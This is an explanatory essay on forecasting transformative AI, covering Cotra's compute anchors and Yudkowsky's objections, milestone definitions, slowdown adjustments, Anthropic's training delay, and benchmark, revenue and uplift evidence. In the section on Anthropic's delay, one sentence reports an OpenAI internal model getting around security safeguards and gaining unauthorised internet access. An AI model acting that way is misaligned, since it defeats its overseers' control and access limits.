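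The bound also depends on better algorithms. Karnofsky writes that by 2100 it will be affordable to do as many computations as all animals in history combined. Under Cotra's limits on hardware and spending, the largest training run in 2100 would use about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times less than the evolution anchor's 10^41. So the claim can be true only of effective compute, after decades of algorithmic progress make up the difference. This weakens the bound somewhat, because much of its appeal is that brute force doesn't require new ideas about algorithms.

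There are also obstacles that compute may not overcome. In the debate about Karnofsky's essay, one reader argued that money can buy most of the other things an AI project needs. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend a tenth as much to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to produce training data. Another reader, who knew the research on language, replied that people buy data such as translated texts and labelled videos because they are easy to make. For the hardest tasks, working out what data would teach the skill is itself a research problem. Some feedback also takes calendar time. If an AI has to wait a year to learn whether a decision was good, more chips won't shorten the wait unless developers can simulate the result.

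According to Epoch AI, Cotra argued that the model overestimates the probability of transformative AI in the short term, because of bottlenecks such as regulation, and underestimates it in the long term, because researchers will probably have found a different path. The model is therefore more useful as an upper bound for 2075 than for 2030.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects the whole approach. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Modellers can graph the available computing power, but not the growth of knowledge or how it reduces the computing power needed, and he argues that ignorance of either is enough to ruin the prediction.

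He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster, because nobody knows what the minimum is today.

Cotra estimated the compute requirement from biology. Yudkowsky points out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips obviously use energy too differently for that comparison to help. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computation comparison seriously only because they know so little about how either one computes.

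Researchers will also look for cheaper and faster routes than the one in the model. If AGI arrives in 2040, he expects it to come by a route that forecasters in 2021 didn't know how to take, and the first successful design may not have the properties that the model's inputs describe. He doesn't accept that a steady rate of algorithmic progress accounts for this. If better algorithms only halved the necessary computation every two or three years, someone using the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program for the board game Go, with 8 to 16 times its computing power. But researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train deep networks, and more hardware would not have made up for the ideas they lacked.

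*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* makes a similar point about errors. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is usually within a factor of five, which is why rough estimates often work. But if one of the guesses has no connection to the real quantity, being careful about the other four won't help, and neither will averaging several calculations with the same fault.

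In its strongest form, the objection is that the numbers carry little information about the date, and that a new method could bring AGI much sooner. Yudkowsky saw a tension between these two claims. In his dialogue, an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy asks whether the model gives at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that such a bound assumes the system the model describes would work, which he doubts. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

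The representative then argues that if the brute-force route would work with about as much compute as the model estimates, the model does give an upper bound, and methods that need less compute make its date too late. If the route would fail, the model gives no bound, but there is also no reason to call its date too late. Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice" in this and separates two claims: the biological estimate provides very little information about timing, and his own, separate picture of AI makes him think Cotra's timelines are too long. Only the first claim is a criticism of the model, since the second is a rival forecast that needs its own evidence.

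### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied that Cotra had asked when one route to AI would become affordable, without assuming that AI would be built the way the anchors describe. She had treated each anchor as standing for a wide range of unknown routes of similar difficulty. If researchers find a cheaper route, AI arrives earlier, which is consistent with her estimate being an upper bound.

The two men disagreed about whether the brute-force route would work. Karnofsky thought something not too far from GPT's design was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. He also noted that deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly ten years, so he wouldn't confidently predict that a different approach would take over by 2040.

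He had a good answer to the argument about the brain's 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if machines had begun to match insects when they used about as much power as an insect. Power has no such record, but computation has something like it. That is a reason to expect more compute to make AI more capable, but a weaker reason to trust any particular estimate of how much compute will be enough for transformative AI.

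Readers disagreed about whether a very high upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI is informative. One asked the others to imagine that governments ban every training run more than ten times larger than today's largest, and that someone then proves a run a hundred times larger than today's largest would produce human-level AI. Nobody could carry out that run, but this reader argued that everyone should now expect AI sooner, because researchers could probably reduce the compute needed tenfold. Another reader objected that tenfold reductions are common in computing, but reductions of many orders of magnitude come from a fundamentally different kind of algorithm, whose compute needs can't be inferred from those of the old one.

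Both seem right about the gaps they describe. A bound is most informative to a forecaster when affordable compute is within a few orders of magnitude of it. The three neural network anchors are therefore more useful as bounds than the evolution anchor, which impresses people mainly because it is so high.

Karnofsky also conceded that the model gives no reason for people who expect transformative AI soon on other grounds to change their minds. He meant it mainly for people who start from the intuition that nothing like that is close. The model had lengthened his own timelines, because it showed him that some biological arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought.

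Yudkowsky has a strong case against letting the model generate a timeline. If developers build the first transformative AI by a method other than brute force, the median date for affording brute force isn't the median date for the AI's arrival. His case against using the model to bound the timeline is weaker, because it succeeds only if brute force would fail.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested in 2026 that Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates is essentially that either deep learning succeeds quickly, or researchers see that it won't succeed until the 2050s and find a better method first. This argument doesn't require predicting when the new method will arrive. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind has already happened, with systems that do much more computation while answering a question. Alexander considers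 that change too small to count.

### Does the machinery matter?

Astral Codex Ten recounts a different criticism from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that the whole model amounts to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running trend toward more powerful chips, will continue indefinitely. If it does, he reasoned, people will eventually have enough compute to build AI by even the most absurd method, such as simulating the whole evolution of animals, so the careful comparisons with brains and genomes add little.

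Alexander answers that this is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. He thinks the model is still useful because it calculates when transformative AI would arrive given those assumptions. He is right that it calculates something, but the meteor is a poor comparison because a strike is all-or-nothing, while hardware progress can slow by any amount and change the date accordingly. In the chip-factory example, the slowdown amounted to four orders of magnitude by 2060. Nostalgebraist's criticism therefore weakens the bounds for 2060 and 2100, which depend on many decades of hardware progress, more than it weakens a forecast for the 2030s.

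Alexander accepts the more general point that a complicated-looking model can depend on just one or two inputs, and he agrees that many of Cotra's inputs were rough guesses. He also reports that deleting every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the results, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He is unsure whether this means the averaging worked or Cotra was lucky. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* compares the cancelling anchors to an economist's forecast of 2.5% growth that allows for the Second Coming at one extreme and gifts of alien technology at the other. Even if those extremes cancel, including them would make a prime minister start to wonder about the rest of the forecast.

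One input to the model matters far more than the others. This is useful to a forecaster who wants the model to inform her timeline, because she then knows what to study. If she wants the model to generate the timeline, she should worry that 169 pages of analysis may contain little more evidence than a guess about a growth rate.

However, finding the important input requires giving each input a realistic range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values rather than distributions for core variables, such as how fast compute prices halve. Alexander adds that with distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified those variables as crucial.

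### If the output moved ten years

One way to tell how a forecaster is using a model is to ask whether she would change her mind if its median moved by ten years. If her own median would automatically move by ten years too, the model is generating her timeline. She isn't using it at all if no change to the model would affect her forecast. Yudkowsky would give this second answer, consistent with his view that the number carries almost no information.

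Suppose the model's median moves from 2052 to 2042. Someone using the model to inform her own timeline would first ask why. If the cause is a better measurement of algorithmic progress, she has learned something about the world and should move her estimate part of the way. If a modeller shifted weight from the long horizon to the short one without new evidence, she has learned only about the modeller's opinion. If someone fixed a mistake in the spreadsheet, she should move her estimate only to the extent that she relied on the faulty output.

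The test is useful because the dates alone don't show whether Karnofsky used the model to inform his timeline or let it generate one. He called the model a tool, but he also said in 2021 that his best guesses were similar to its results, and his median of 2060 is only eight years later than the median of Cotra's curve. He could have reached that date by combining a bound with a burden of proof, or by adding a few years to the model's date. His reasoning implies a way to tell which. He gave a 50% probability by 2060 because developers would by then be able to afford even enormous training runs. If a revised model moved that point to 2050, he should change his forecast. If the revision only lowered the anchors that already require the least compute, the model's median would still come earlier, but his probability for 2060 should hardly move.

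## Which event, and under which conditions, does a model's date refer to?

Karnofsky's median of 2060 is eight years later than the 2052 date from Cotra's curve, but the two dates refer to different events. Karnofsky was forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, while Cotra's curve estimates when some developer could afford to train it. Someone who accepted her curve completely could still say 2060 if they thought developers would need eight more years to turn affordable compute into a working system. So before deciding how far to depart from a model's date, a forecaster has to work out what the model implies about the event she is forecasting, under the conditions she has in mind.

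### Four milestones

Forecasters have used at least four milestones that are easy to mistake for one another.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
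| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best human experts at almost every cognitive task |
| Transformative AI | AI has an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's |

The tests for Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher are based on which of two things a company would give up. A company could pass either test while its human staff were still useful. It could also reach any milestone except transformative AI before the public noticed much, because only transformative AI is defined by what happens outside the company.

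A forecaster may move a model's date later for one milestone and earlier for another. The AI Futures Project reported that in January 2026 Eli Lifland's median for Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his group's model gave, while his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's gap between the two milestones was too long because the model left out AI's effects on hardware research and on the wider economy.

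Looser terms cause more trouble. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everybody's death. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to specify what the term meant before anyone could check the prediction.

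The AI Futures Project combined forecasts of different events when it compiled a history of its members' median dates for AGI. For Daniel Kokotajlo, it used his 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030 as the November 2020 entry, and his date for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs as the November 2023 entry. For Lifland in 2021, it used a forecast of transformative AI. The group quotes the original statements, so a careful reader can see the substitutions, but the graph doesn't show whether a date moved because the forecaster changed his view or because the forecast was of a different event.

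### From affordable compute to a changed economy

Cotra's model estimates when the compute needed to train transformative AI becomes affordable, the AI Futures Project's model estimates when a system exists, and Barnett's definition of transformative AI requires the economy to have already changed. A forecaster can convert between these dates by adding or subtracting the lag she expects at each step.

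Nobody has measured the lag between affordable compute and a working transformative system. Cotra's own forecast was so close to her curve that she seems to have allowed almost no lag. The lag could even be negative if developers find a cheaper method first.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model left out part of this lag. It let a better algorithm improve AI as soon as researchers found it, although in practice a developer must first train a system that uses it. Adding the training time made progress after Automated Coder somewhat slower in the model and very fast progress less likely.

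Even a modest lag between affordable compute and a working system can greatly lower the probability of having the system by a given year. Suppose a model gives equal chances that the compute becomes affordable in 2030, 2035 or 2040, and the forecaster thinks the system is equally likely to follow immediately or six years later, whichever year that is. The system then has six equally likely arrival dates: 2030, 2035, 2036, 2040, 2041 and 2046. The chance of a working system by 2035 is therefore 33%, compared with 67% for affordable compute.

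Forecasters disagree much more about how long a capable system would take to change the economy. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. She asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make each calendar year. Two people who both expect AGI in 2028 could give very different answers, and so very different dates for transformative AI.

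The length of this lag depends on how quickly AI raises the growth rate. Barnett's threshold is a 30% rise in world output in one year. If growth starts at 3% a year, reaching that threshold takes a little over three doublings of the growth rate. Growth would reach the threshold three or four years after the system arrives if AI doubles the growth rate every year, or about 17 years after if each doubling takes five years.

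Barnett's 2023 median for transformative AI was 2045, while Kokotajlo's early-2026 median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2030. Someone who expects the slower of those two economic responses could hold both views.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Two forecasts of the same event can mean different things if only one assumes that nobody will slow AI development down. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead decided that all their forecasts would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They thought this would be more informative than allowing for the many possible degrees of slowdown.

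The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts are harder to interpret, which makes comparisons with them less reliable. The group's supplementary materials had implied that its members were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the group admitted that they hadn't thought much about the question and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. If a member had previously allowed for regulation, the new condition alone would make that member's date earlier.

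The condition also changes what the late part of a distribution means. On the assumption that nobody would hold development back, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was January 2030, but his 90th percentile was October 2070. He therefore gave a one-in-ten chance that full automation of coding would take more than 44 years. That chance has to reflect doubts about the technology or the model, because the condition excludes delays from regulation.

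The wording of the condition matters too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which gave the group's new forecasts in November 2026, assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is looser than assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, because it still allows for slowdowns that nobody chose, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown is the right kind for a government deciding whether to impose one. If the forecast included the government's likely response, officials might see a late date and conclude that they needn't act, even though the date was late only because the forecaster expected them to act. Someone planning a career or a pension wants to know what will actually happen, so she has to adjust the forecast for a possible slowdown.

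### Putting the slowdown back in

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a milestone arrives by 2030 if there is no slowdown. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and that a slowdown would lower the chance of arrival by 2030 to 30%. Her overall probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 42% + 9% = 51%

If she compared her 51% directly with a model's no-slowdown figure of 60%, she would see a disagreement of nine percentage points where there is none. She would count the slowdown twice if she lowered the model's figure "because of regulation" and then did this calculation on the result.

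A forecaster has to repeat the calculation for each year she cares about, because a slowdown that postpones transformative AI by two years might change the probability for 2030 a lot and the probability for 2050 almost not at all.

The calculation also uses the same chance of a slowdown whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. Governments and companies are probably more likely to intervene when progress is fast. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 40% in the cases where AI would otherwise arrive by 2030, and 15% in the rest. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30% (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15%). If a slowdown still delays half of the affected arrivals past 2030, the probability of arrival by 2030 is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), or 48% rather than 51%. The correction is small here, but it grows as the link between fast progress and intervention gets stronger.

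The probability of arrival given a slowdown is usually the hardest number to choose, because "slowdown" could mean anything from a few weeks' delay at one company to an international ban. If the forecaster counts minor delays, the chance of a slowdown is high but its effect is tiny. If a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and lowers the probability of arrival only from 60% to 59%, her overall figure is 59.7%.

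### Anthropic's six-week delay

OpenAI delayed training in September 2026 after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a training delay at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

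Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers set during training. No incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

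The next day the AI Futures Project published a far smaller estimate. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports that, in the group's model, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, and two to three days is the delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The second delay is shorter because the group assumed that research would continue in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments and improve algorithms with the help of their existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

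Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. To use an invented number, suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the existing one does. Going without it for 42 days would then lose Anthropic 0.06 × 42, or about two and a half days of research.

This also explains why a shorter delay can matter more if a company repeats it. Amodei said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimated that if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two weeks later and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay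 superintelligence by 37 days. The delay more than doubles from the first of these milestones to the last because each new model adds another wait.

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that if this requirement began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, it would delay Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months.

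Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned how much Anthropic was giving up. One suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. If so, even a delay estimate of two to three days could be too high. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would slow the research that the group's estimate assumes will continue, so the delay could be longer.

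Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, so losing it matters commercially, but it has little effect on a timeline. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in a particular year, spread evenly over the year, a three-day delay moves less than 0.2 percentage points of that probability past the end of the year, and a five-month delay moves about eight points.

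Anthropic's delay therefore shouldn't count as the slowdown that halved the chance of arrival by 2030 in the 51% calculation. Strictly speaking, the delay does mean that AI development was no longer going as fast as technically feasible, but it is too small to break the looser condition of no substantial slowdown.

### How newspapers compared 2027 with 2030

The newspapers that reported a slip in the AI Futures Project's forecast in January 2026 mismatched both the event and the statistic. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", but the forecast it described was for when AI would be able to code autonomously. That is a much earlier event than the destruction of humanity and doesn't make it certain.

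The larger confusion was between the mode and the median. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that the year in the title was their most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. How far Kokotajlo's forecast seems to have moved depends on which of his numbers a reader compares.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent change |
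|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year with most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| Most likely year with median | 2027 | End of 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

The AI Futures Project complained that *The Washington Post* had compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look about a year larger than the medians show. Comparing a most likely year with a median can make a forecaster seem to have changed her mind when she hasn't. If Kokotajlo had published only the most likely year of his early 2026 distribution one week and only its median the next, his forecast would have seemed to move later by two years or more.

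*The Independent* even quoted Kokotajlo explaining that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer still. The reporters had some excuse, because the group had put 2027 in the title and later conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

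## What evidence do forecasters set beside a compute-based model?

Once a forecaster has matched the event a model predicts and the conditions it assumes to her own, she can compare its date with evidence that doesn't depend on a guess at how much compute is required. Historical evidence includes how often people succeed in building the technologies they attempt and how the world economy has grown over thousands of years. Evidence from current AI includes the tasks it can complete, what customers pay for it and how much it speeds up programmers. She can also consult other forecasts. The dates from these sources range from 2028 to well after 2100, and several of the sources overlap more than they seem to.

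### Base rates

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors, Tom Davidson deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began at Dartmouth, and has since learned only how much effort goes into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

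Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success after n failures in a row at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as an attempt, researchers had failed 64 times by 2020, so the chance for the following year was 1/66. The chance of success within 16 years was 16/81, or about 20%. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which is far too high.

Davidson therefore chose a lower chance for the first year. He compared AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. If the first-year chance is 1/X, then with his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower it, the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/(X + 79). His central value gives 16/379, or about 4%.

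The result is higher if an attempt means a fixed percentage increase in effort instead of a year. The number of AI researchers and the compute they use were both growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain unusually many attempts. Davidson's central estimate was 8% when he counted researchers' working years and 15% when he counted compute. He gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His combined estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

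This method allows for the possibility that a technology fails to appear for reasons nobody thought to model, which compute-based models handle badly. It also shows that past failure to develop AGI is weaker evidence than it looks. In the central case, 64 years without AGI lower the probability of developing it in a 16-year period only from 5% to 4%. Someone who assigns a much lower probability must have believed from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

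The main weakness is the first-year chance, which determines most of the result and comes from loose comparisons. The method also leaves out nearly everything people have learned about AI since 1956. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for further evidence, and he has moved a long way from it. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he wrote that he had made a "strong update towards shorter timelines" because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised.

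### Economic growth

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) extrapolated the growth of the world economy. Over thousands of years, economic growth has tended to speed up as the economy got larger. A trend like that reaches infinity on a definite date. For example, if an economy takes 20 years to double and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 20 / (1 − 0.75), or 80 years.

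Roodman's model adds random variation, so it gives a distribution of dates at which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. A later version of the paper (Roodman, 2026) keeps that median, starts from 10,000 BCE or earlier, and finds such an explosion "all but inevitable". Because infinite output is impossible, Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run. When he lets the economy use up natural resources, the explosion can turn into a collapse.

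Roodman's model uses world output, which reflects every obstacle that has slowed economic growth, including the many that compute-based models omit. But the model doesn't include AI, so a forecaster who uses it for AI timelines has to assume that AI will cause the next acceleration. The model also has trouble fitting the steady growth of recent decades, the period most relevant to a forecast.

An older extrapolation of this kind failed. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman describes how, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were joking about the date, but the curve did fit the past. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

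Growth history is more useful for checking whether a model's date is economically possible. Davidson made this check in another report for Open Philanthropy. Strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would have ruled out transformative AI this century, whatever date Cotra's model gave, but he found none. This removes an objection to dates like 2050 but provides little evidence for them.

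### Benchmarks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what AI can do in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the time people needed. The AI's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the AI can manage, and that the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

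To get a date, a forecaster decides how long a horizon the milestone needs and counts the doublings:

wait = log2(horizon needed / current horizon) × doubling time

The length of tasks that AI models can finish, called their time horizon, has been doubling faster. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

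Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI needs a horizon of one working year to automate coding. That is about 50 times longer than a one-week horizon, so getting from one to the other takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months. If she thinks it needs a horizon of ten working years, getting there takes 32 months. Nobody knows which horizon is right, and it isn't clear that any finite one is enough.

METR has struggled to keep its test hard enough. In January 2026 it enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. In a progress report the next month, METR described the new version as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do almost all of it. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

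Errors in measuring the horizon have little effect on the date. ErnestScribbler's LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. This could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by a little over four months. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which shifts the date by about two months.

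A more serious problem is that doublings may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can therefore hide changes in how fast AI is improving.

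The test also differs from real work. METR's human testers don't know the code when they start a task. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that someone familiar with it might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. He also points out that a 50% success rate is too low for a company that wants to replace its staff. By METR's rule of thumb, an AI at that level always succeeds on a third of the tasks, sometimes succeeds on another third and never succeeds on the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the middle third.

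Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. The November update included some that require judgement, and AI did worse on them. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard for an employee.

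Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap. He found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which delays the date by a year and a half at the current pace if the gap stays the same size. Naam argues that it is growing, which would make the delay longer.

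Time horizons still have an advantage over comparisons with the brain, because they reflect improvements in data and training methods without anyone having to model the causes. For that reason, the AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to set the compute requirement in its model. A forecaster who compares that version of the model with METR's time-horizon trend is therefore partly comparing the trend with itself.

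### Revenue

Customers pay for AI to do real work, so revenue avoids the problem of artificial tasks. The simplest method extends the revenue trend until AI companies earn as much as the world economy produces, roughly $100 trillion a year. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project started with revenue of about $20 billion a year, assumed it would grow 4.1-fold annually, and projected that it would reach that level around the end of 2031.

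Revenue extrapolations depend heavily on which growth rate a forecaster extends. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, after growing for five and a half months at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. Wiblin calculated that if this continued, the company's revenue would equal world output in early 2028. In August the AI Futures Project expected something like 5- to 7-fold growth a year. At 6-fold growth, Anthropic's revenue would match world output in the second half of 2030.

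Nobody believes that one company will earn the entire world's income, so the projection is useful only if AI becomes transformative at some lower revenue, and it is unclear what that revenue is. If revenue grows 6-fold a year, a threshold of $10 trillion instead of $100 trillion brings the date forward by about 15 months. Every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off, though AI could be an exception if it can do every kind of work.

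Revenue can also rise without AI becoming more capable. A company can move chips from research to serving customers, or earn a higher margin on the same service. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. This shows that the company wasn't growing by selling at a loss, but some of the revenue reflects what customers were willing to pay during a chip shortage.

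### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project now prefers to use uplift, measured inside the AI companies. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, so programmers with an uplift of 2x get twice as much done. Without AI, uplift is 1x, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus one. The method assumes that this contribution grows exponentially.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2x and the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months. He thought Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of 20x. The contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19:

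log2(19 / 1) = 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months = about 21 months

This gives a date of around May 2028. The target has little effect on the date, because using the median of 32x from the group's full model would add only four months.

The current uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. One METR study found a speed-up between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own average speed-up at 4x, although people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

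| Coding uplift today | Doublings to 20x | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x, within the range of METR's study | 7.6 | 38 months |
| 2x, Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 4x, the Anthropic staff survey | 2.7 | 13 months |

METR has begun testing a better way to measure such changes. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight working hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The trial compares two AI models, so its result can't replace the 2x in Kokotajlo's calculation. But a series of such trials could show how fast uplift is growing without relying on people's impressions of their own productivity.

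Uplift is closer than any benchmark to what the Automated Coder milestone describes, and it includes the messy parts of real programming. It is less informative about milestones beyond coding. Wiblin notes that as AI takes over coding, other work makes up more of a researcher's day, and a shortage of chips for experiments may then hold research back.

Newer estimates are much higher than Kokotajlo's 2x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that AI was speeding up researchers' work at Anthropic perhaps tenfold. She inferred this from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Her figure covers all research work, so it doesn't belong in the coding formula. If coding uplift were also 10x, though, the wait at Kokotajlo's doubling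 time would be about five months.

### Surveys and markets

Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. A 2023 survey asked thousands of people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, but the median for a question about automating every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

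The AI Futures Project points to another problem with the survey. Researchers answered differently depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. The group concluded that most experts hadn't thought much about forecasting AGI. Building AI systems is a different skill from forecasting, but researchers may know about technical obstacles that a simple trend leaves out.

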